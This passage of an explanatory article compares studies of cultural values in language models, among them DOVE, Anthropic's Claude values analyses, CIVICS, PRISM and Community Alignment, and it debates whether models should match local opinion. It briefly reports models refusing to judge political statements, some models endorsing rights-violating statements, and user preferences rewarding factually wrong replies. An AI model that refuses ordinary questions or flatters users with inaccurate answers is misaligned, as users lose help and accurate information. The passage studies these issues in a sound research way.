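DOVE can only compare a model with people who publish essays and blog posts, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this is a narrow group. The WVS tries to interview a cross-section of each country, including people who would never write about the meaning of life online.

The sources also differ between countries. The American texts come partly from a collection of blogs, the Chinese ones partly from a collection of school-style essays, and the Korean ones partly from petitions. The American sample may therefore contain more young diarists, like the blogger who wrote about death after spending the morning with a copy of *Chicken Soup for the Preteen Soul*, and the Korean sample more people arguing a case. If so, a model that writes tidy argumentative essays will look more Korean. This might explain why even the American models scored highest for Korea, even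 though survey answers lean Western.

People and models also wrote for different reasons. The human authors chose their own subjects, and a language model later identified the topics from their writing. A Korean author wrote a post urging readers to find a man who puts his family's happiness first and to avoid one who is obsessed with drinking with his friends. Given the topic of a good partner, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote a general essay about listening, vulnerability and autonomy. Some of that contrast probably arose because the Korean author had a grievance, while the model was responding to an assignment. Asking people in each country to write about the same topics would remove this difference.

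The 824 topics fall into 16 categories, such as family roles, friendship and personal growth, but there is no category for politics. Two graduate students reviewed a sample of 100 topics and judged that all of them could bring out values. In only about 74 percent of their judgements did they find that a topic could also reveal differences between countries.

### Values in conversations with Claude

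Anthropic's studies use real conversations, so researchers don't have to invent topics. *Values in the Wild* (2025) drew on 700,000 anonymized conversations. According to AI News' *How does AI judge*, these came from one week in February 2025, and Anthropic kept the 308,210 with requests that called for some subjective judgement.

A Claude model listed the values expressed in each reply, producing the 3,307 values that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues later used. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8 percent of the extracted values they checked.

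The values depended heavily on the request. In Anthropic's summary, "healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in advice about relationships and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. They also depended on the user. VentureBeat's *Anthropic just analyzed 700,000 Claude conversations* reports that Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28.2 percent of conversations, reframed them in 6.6 percent and resisted them in 3 percent. A single list of Claude's most frequent values would therefore reflect what people ask for as much as it reflects the model.

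### Four axes and 20 languages

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* tried to separate the two. The team sampled 309,815 subjective conversations, split equally across three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each pair of model and language. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

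The researchers merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in each conversation and recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. The researchers statistically removed differences linked to these three things, so that Claude would not look warmer in Hindi only because Hindi speakers asked for emotional support more often.

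They then looked for values that tend to appear together. Replies that express warmth, for example, often also express encouragement, and less often rigor. Dimensionality reduction turns such patterns into a few axes, and a conversation's position on an axis depends on which of its values are present. The team kept four:

- **Deference and caution:** going along with what the user wants, or guarding against harm.
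- **Warmth and rigor:** encouragement and care, or accuracy and precision.
- **Depth and brevity:** explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- **Candor and execution:** admitting uncertainty, or delivering a polished result.

Together the axes account for about 15 percent of the variation that remains after the controls. Four axes would account for only about 1 percent if the 339 labels were unrelated and varied equally. The Decoder also reports that only the first two axes contrast true opposites. The other two contrast depth with brevity and candor with execution, and both values in either pair could appear in the same conversation.

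The differences between models were small. The table gives each model's average position in standard deviations from the overall mean, where Anthropic states it.

| Model | Deference or caution | Warmth or rigor | Depth or brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Deference 0.14 | Warmth 0.17 | Brevity 0.14 |
| Opus 4.6 | Deference 0.09 | Rigor 0.10 | Brevity 0.08 |
| Opus 4.7 | Caution 0.24 | – | Depth 0.23 |

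The largest gap, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on caution, is 0.38 standard deviations. If positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the models were identical.

Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.7 leans most towards rigor doesn't fit these figures. Each model supplied a third of the conversations, so the three positions on an axis should average about zero. That puts Opus 4.7 at about 0.07 towards rigor, behind Opus 4.6.

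Language mattered most for warmth and rigor and for candor and execution.

| Axis | Languages at one end | Languages at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference and caution | Deference: Arabic | Caution: English |
| Warmth and rigor | Warmth: Hindi, Arabic | Rigor: English, Russian |
| Depth and brevity | Depth: English | Brevity: Arabic |
| Candor and execution | Candor: Dutch | Execution: Indonesian |

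In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humor and affirmed people's ideas more often. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. Anthropic's text gives the size of the gaps between models, but for languages it only names those at the ends of each axis, so it's unclear how often users would notice the difference.

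Anthropic doesn't know what causes this variation. Training may work less consistently in languages with less data, or the data may contain more professional writing in some languages than in others. Claude may also be following different conversational norms in different languages, in which case some of the variation could be welcome.

### Can the labels be trusted across languages?

Sonnet 4.6 labelled the replies and also wrote a third of them. If it treats its own style of encouragement as the norm, it could miss warmth in its own replies or overstate the lack of it in other models' replies. The profiles match what Anthropic's staff and users say about the models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the method measures something real. This is weak support because the match concerns the models' general character and doesn't test the language results.

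Labelling errors could especially distort comparisons between languages. A labeller might label ordinary politeness in Hindi as warmth, or ordinary directness in Russian as rigor. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but couldn't rule out remaining bias. Translation is a sensible check because it changes the language while keeping the content the same. But a translated reply may lack the polite forms that a reply originally written in that language would contain, and those forms are the features most likely to mislead the labeller.

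The controls have limits too. Users choose to use Claude, and people who write to it in Indonesian may differ from those who write in Dutch in age, occupation or experience with chatbots. Requests with the same task and topic can also differ in tone or detail.

Controlling for the user's values may also remove too much. If Hindi speakers express more warmth and Claude responds in kind, the control removes part of that difference, although users still experience it. Users' later messages also respond to Claude's earlier ones, so the values they express are partly a result of the behavior the study is trying to explain. The study therefore estimates how Claude differs between languages after these adjustments, and this difference may be larger or smaller than the one users see.

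Outsiders can't settle these questions by relabelling the same conversations with another model, because the conversations are private. However, Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page links to a dataset for independent research, which may allow some checks. Other teams could also apply the method to public archives of chatbot conversations, like those used for Value Portrait. That would test whether similar axes appear in other companies' models, but not whether Anthropic's figures for Claude are right.

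### Essays or conversations?

Unlike Anthropic's method, DOVE compares models' writing with people's. Anyone with the texts and the codebook can repeat it, and Lee and colleagues say testing a model costs about $3. The method can show that a model's essays emphasize autonomy more and family duty less than a given collection of human essays does. It doesn't yet justify calling one model more Korean than another, and it doesn't show what a model would tell a user who asks whether to move in with an aging parent.

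Anthropic's method covers the replies that users receive, in far more languages. With the same labeller and controls, it can detect that a new model warns people more often than the previous one. But nobody knows how warm or rigorous a Hindi speaker would be when commenting on a friend's business plan, so the study can't show whether Claude's values are closer to those of its Hindi-speaking or Russian-speaking users.

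The two methods also cover different kinds of values. DOVE's codes include filial devotion, social justice and spiritual transcendence, which overlap with the subjects of the WVS. Anthropic's axes mostly describe how Claude treats the person it is talking to. Two models could have the same position on all four axes and still give opposite advice about religion or obedience. The axes would not show such differences, though the 339 labels might.

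Researchers could collect data for the missing comparison by taking ordinary requests from a public archive, asking people in several countries to answer them as they would answer a friend, and having models answer the same requests. They could then use DOVE's distance to compare the human replies with the model replies, and annotators from each country could check the labels. Computing would cost $3 a model, so most of the budget would go to the people who write and read the answers.

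## Who writes the questions and what counts as a good score

In a translated survey, people everywhere answer questions about the topics its authors thought important. A respondent in Lagos can reject every answer to a question about abortion, but can't replace that question with one about what a successful man owes his cousins. Four projects take more of their material from the places or people being studied. Better material does not settle whether a model should match its reference population at all.

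### CIVICS: statements from eight countries

*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) collects 699 statements in German, Italian, French, English and Turkish, published by governments, parties, civil rights groups and news agencies. They cover immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy. Native or near-native speakers on the team chose the statements, so the Turkish items, for example, weren't adapted from American ones. One German statement, from the far-right party AfD, demands an end to the legal and social privileges of Turkish citizens in Germany, a topic an international survey would have no reason to include.

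The team asked five chat models whether each statement was true, giving them every statement in its original language and the non-English ones also in English translation. The models refused 351 times, and 257 of these refusals came from Alibaba's Qwen. At least 240 refusals were to English translations, although the models received more originals than translations. A test in English alone would have overstated how often the models refuse to discuss these subjects in German or Turkish.

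Pistilli and colleagues report the most refusals on LGBTQI rights and treat the number of refusals as a sign of how sensitive a topic is. But the refusal rate was about the same, 5 to 6 percent of replies, on every topic except surrogacy.

Asking whether a statement is "true" also mixes values with facts. One British statement is that a surrogate is the child's legal parent at birth. Cohere's Command-R called it true and Mistral said it was not universally true. Both answers are right, because the law differs between countries.

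The sources are institutions rather than ordinary people, and they cover eight countries, none in Africa or Latin America. Five of the researchers labelled the values in the statements, using human rights documents as a guide. All five are White and live in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. Local material also makes countries harder to compare. If a model agrees with more Turkish statements than Italian ones, that may be because the Turkish statements are milder.

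### PRISM: participants write the prompts

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let participants choose the questions. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. The participants lived in far fewer countries; Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, count 35 among the 1,396 participants they reanalysed.

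Most participants held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

Models ranked differently among different groups of participants. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 people were very noisy. In the representative American sample, participants gave even the most popular model their highest rating only 45 percent of the time when it was one of the options.

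People can prefer different replies without having different values. Chen and colleagues found that length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly related to PRISM's ratings as text features meant to capture qualities such as factuality and safety. Information about the individual participant improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of all participants' ratings combined improved them by 1.11 points. Each person had only about six conversations, too few to estimate individual tastes well, so 0.13 may understate how much people differ. Still, these results show that PRISM's ratings are weak evidence about any one person's values.

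### What 1,500 people asked for

Before the conversations, PRISM participants wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded all 1,500 answers. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of the answers, and no other value came up in more than 23 percent.

These figures reflect what came to mind first, so they don't cover everything people want. When asked directly about factuality, participants rated its importance at 89 out of 100 on average.

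The open answers show more clearly what people mean. Some participants who asked for truth wanted citations or expert consensus. Others wanted all sides of an argument, and a few wanted facts that "political correctness" might suppress, so a model could satisfy one group and look dishonest to another.

Participants also disagreed about some traits. Of the 15 percent who mentioned human-like behavior, 57 percent wanted it, 33 percent rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. Many answers included conditions, such as that the AI should never sound human unless the user asks it to. People can't state such conditions by rating one reply against another.

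Participants wrote their requests in their own words, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale chose most of the categories, which they took from ValueCompass, adding two and changing three. Nine categories, including "inner harmony" and "world beauty", matched no request, which is unsurprising because the list was made for human values and the requests were instructions for a chatbot. Two human coders agreed only moderately (κ = 0.49).

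The researchers also checked 50 of the conversations for factual errors. Twelve replies made factual claims, and nine of these contained a mistake. In two cases the user preferred the reply with the most mistakes. Training a model on such ratings could make it less truthful, even though truthfulness was the most common request.

PRISM includes only English speakers who do paid online tasks. According to the participant table in *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, 65 percent of the original sample were White and half were under 35. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale count only one African country and two South American countries in PRISM.

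### Community Alignment: replies that differ in values

Ratings can reveal a preference only if one of the replies fits it. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss and would like a reply that draws on their faith. If all four models send secular advice, the user's choice among them won't reveal that preference.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the Meta team, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts in a local language and chose between four replies. For most prompts, two replies represented opposite ends of one axis of the cultural map, one was balanced, and one was a default answer from Llama. The team also had 21 models answer the same prompts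 freely, and GPT-4o judged which values their answers favored.

In every country, people's choices were spread over all four quarters of the map, but the models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expression quarter. Only 41 percent of people scored at least as high on both axes as the lowest-scoring models.

The spread among people is partly noise. Each person made only about seven choices per axis, and someone who picked at random among the three value-coded replies would often score far from the center. But random choices would not push the models to one side. The gap between the models and the average person, who was close to balanced, is therefore better evidence than the 41 percent.

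When the researchers drew four separate replies from one model, 15 percent of the sets included a traditional reply. They then asked the model to write all four at once and make them "represent diverse values", and the share rose to 60 percent. The share of sets that included a reply favoring survival values rose from 30 to 53 percent.

The team used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 annotators from the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. The annotators wrote some of the prompts themselves. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can see where people disagree. PRISM's design doesn't allow this.

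The dataset's annotators all came through a data-labelling platform, and none were from Africa, the Middle East or East Asia. A language model wrote the replies they chose between, so an Indian annotator who prefers the traditional reply is choosing the model's version of a traditional answer, which may not be what a traditional Indian would say.

### Global Dialogues: what people want from AI

The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI, asks people about AI itself. According to its *Global Dialogues* page, participants recruited through the survey company Prolific discuss key issues online for 15 to 60 minutes. The project had run seven rounds by the end of 2025, each with about 1,000 people from 55 to 65 countries.

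*When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that, in a round on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, nearly half of participants wanted stricter rules for them than for ordinary apps. Most held the builders primarily responsible, rather than users or regulators. Answers like these could help people decide how much say the public should have over a model's advice about marriage, but they can't show whether that advice resembles Kenyan or Brazilian opinion.

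The organization's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes the participants as a representative sample of the globe. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, tested that description, although Hadfield works for the organization. Their index is

index = 1 − ½ × Σ |share of the sample − share of the world population|

where the sum runs over all groups. If 80 percent of a sample lives in cities but only 55 percent of the population does, the index is 1 − ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.75.

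The seven rounds averaged 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continents, but only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age, such as Moroccan women in their thirties. Even a perfectly planned sample of 1,000 could reach only 0.79 for these combinations. Researchers can give more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this makes the results less precise. After weighting for country, gender and age, an average round was about as precise as a random sample of 189 people. Rural participants were especially scarce, and weighting can't make up for a group with no participants.

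The World Values Survey (WVS) scored lower on the index, at 0.20, because it covered fewer countries than Global Dialogues. But its samples were large, equivalent to about 5,700 people per wave after weighting, so it provides more information about the countries it covers.

*PLURAL* (2026) generates synthetic data from the survey answers of 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories, rather than recruiting participants. This improves coverage, but it again relies on questions chosen by the survey designers.

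### Should a model match the local population?

Suppose 70 percent of people in some country agree that a husband should always know where his wife is. Researchers give a model the statement 100 times in the local language, without naming a country, and 5 of its answers are "agree." If the only options are "agree" and "disagree," the alignment score is 1 − |0.70 − 0.05| = 0.35.

If the standard is that a model should match the local population, the model has failed. The best reason for this standard is that local people have to live with the consequences of the advice. Putting a career before one's parents does more harm in a country where parents have no pension. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that without local matching, a few companies end up imposing their own values on everyone else.

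But the user may be a wife who wants to know whether she has to report her movements, and the majority's opinion may be what she needs help with. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) studied this conflict in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* They gave WVS questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, BLOOM and Qwen, and measured how closely the answers matched those of WEIRD countries. Three language models then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters, from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa.

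Models whose answers were less WEIRD, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to give answers that violated human rights, especially on gender and equality. Some models agreed with the statement about husbands, and some agreed that a man who can't father children "is not a real man". The regional charters make it harder to dismiss the result as a purely Western judgement.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In a manual check, 91 percent of the judges' verdicts were accurate, so if the judges made more errors on some of the five models than on others, those errors could produce a difference of 2 to 4 percent. BLOOM and Qwen were also among the judges. BLOOM is an old model that answered every question in one fixed format. It may have agreed with sexist statements because it tends to agree or to pick certain options, which would make it look less WEIRD even though it represented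 no other culture better. The conflict doesn't depend on these figures, because a model can't both match people's views and uphold a right that most of them reject.

PRISM's participants rated the importance of a model matching their values at 54 out of 100 on average, the lowest of seven qualities, though their ratings varied widely.

### Should it represent the range of views?

Under a second standard, the model's answers should reflect disagreement within the country. Agreeing 5 times out of 100 is still a failure, but so is agreeing every time, because 30 percent of people disagree. National averages hide large differences between individuals, and a model that always gives the majority's answer leaves out everyone else's views.

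Common ways of scoring encourage models to always give the majority answer. Suppose 70 percent of people agree with a statement, and researchers compare the model with one person at a time. A model that always agrees matches 70 percent of people. A model that agrees at random 70 percent of the time reproduces the distribution exactly, but on average it matches only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent.

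Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found this pattern in practice. They trained six small open models on WVS answers from 14 countries, then had the models answer as other respondents from the same countries, given details such as their age, sex and education. Two scores use the same measure of similarity, which gives partial credit for nearby answers on ordered scales:

alignment = average similarity between the model's answers and the real people's

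diversity = average of (1 − similarity) between the model's answers for people from different countries

Alignment and diversity scores are both scaled to run from 0 to 100. Alignment rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, while diversity fell sharply. Real people's answers have a diversity score of 37.9.

| Model | Diversity before training | Trained on all 14 countries | Trained without the US and Australia |
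|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

People used 3.6 different options per question on average, while the trained models used little more than one. Leaving out the American and Australian training data didn't fix this, so the models weren't simply copying those two countries.

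The researchers suggest that training compresses cultural differences into too few dimensions inside the model. The arithmetic above explains at least part of the result more simply, since a model that can't predict an individual's answer scores best by giving the most common answer, or a middle one on an ordered scale. The human figure of 37.9 is also not quite the right target, because it includes differences between individuals that nobody could predict from their country, age and education. A model could reach it only by adding random variation. Still, a diversity of 0.5 means the model answers almost identically for a Nigerian and a New Zealander, which an alignment score alone would not show.

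Representing a range of views is harder in advice than in a survey. If the model reproduced the national split, it would tell seven out of ten wives, chosen at random, that their husbands should always know where they are, and tell the other three the opposite. It could instead describe both views to everyone. That works for a question about tax policy, but here it would present a wife's freedom as one reasonable option among others.

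### Should it adapt only when asked?

Under a third standard, the model should keep one default position and change it only when the user asks. The score of 0.35 isn't a failure by this standard, because nobody in the example asked for a local view. Researchers would need a second measurement, with country prompting, to see whether the model can give one. Claude's small response to a named country wouldn't be a fault either, since a user who says where they live hasn't asked for their neighbors' opinions.

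This approach is appealing because the model doesn't have to guess people's values from their nationality. It also fits the "unless requested" conditions that many PRISM participants wrote. But somebody still has to choose the default, which users will get unless they ask for something else.

Users may also find it hard to ask for what they want. Chen and colleagues found that participants' general priorities didn't predict how much they cared about length, but comments asking for shorter or longer answers did. A setting like "respect my culture" may therefore help less than a specific request like "assume that my parents will live with us".

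### Should it hold some values everywhere?

The fourth standard holds certain values fixed, whatever the local majority thinks. If equality between spouses is one of them, the model in the example passes because it almost always rejects the statement. A model that agreed with the statement 70 times out of 100 would fail this standard, even though it would get a perfect alignment score of 1.

Fixed values protect people who have little power where they live, whom a national average is most likely to overlook. But it is hard to decide who should write the list of values. A company could call its own preferences universal, and even widely supported limits have opponents. Among the 11 percent of PRISM participants who mentioned guardrails on what an AI may say, 65 percent wanted them and 23 percent rejected them. Human rights charters are a better starting point than one company's opinion, but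 they leave many ordinary questions open, such as whether a daughter should hire a carer for her mother or have her mother move in.

Developers could combine the standards. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", in which users can adjust a model within certain shared rules. The model's position on equality between spouses might then be fixed, while its advice about elderly parents could vary with the user's wishes. Researchers would have to score the fixed and adjustable questions separately, because a gap between the model's answers and local public opinion could be intentional on the fixed questions but a fault on the adjustable ones.
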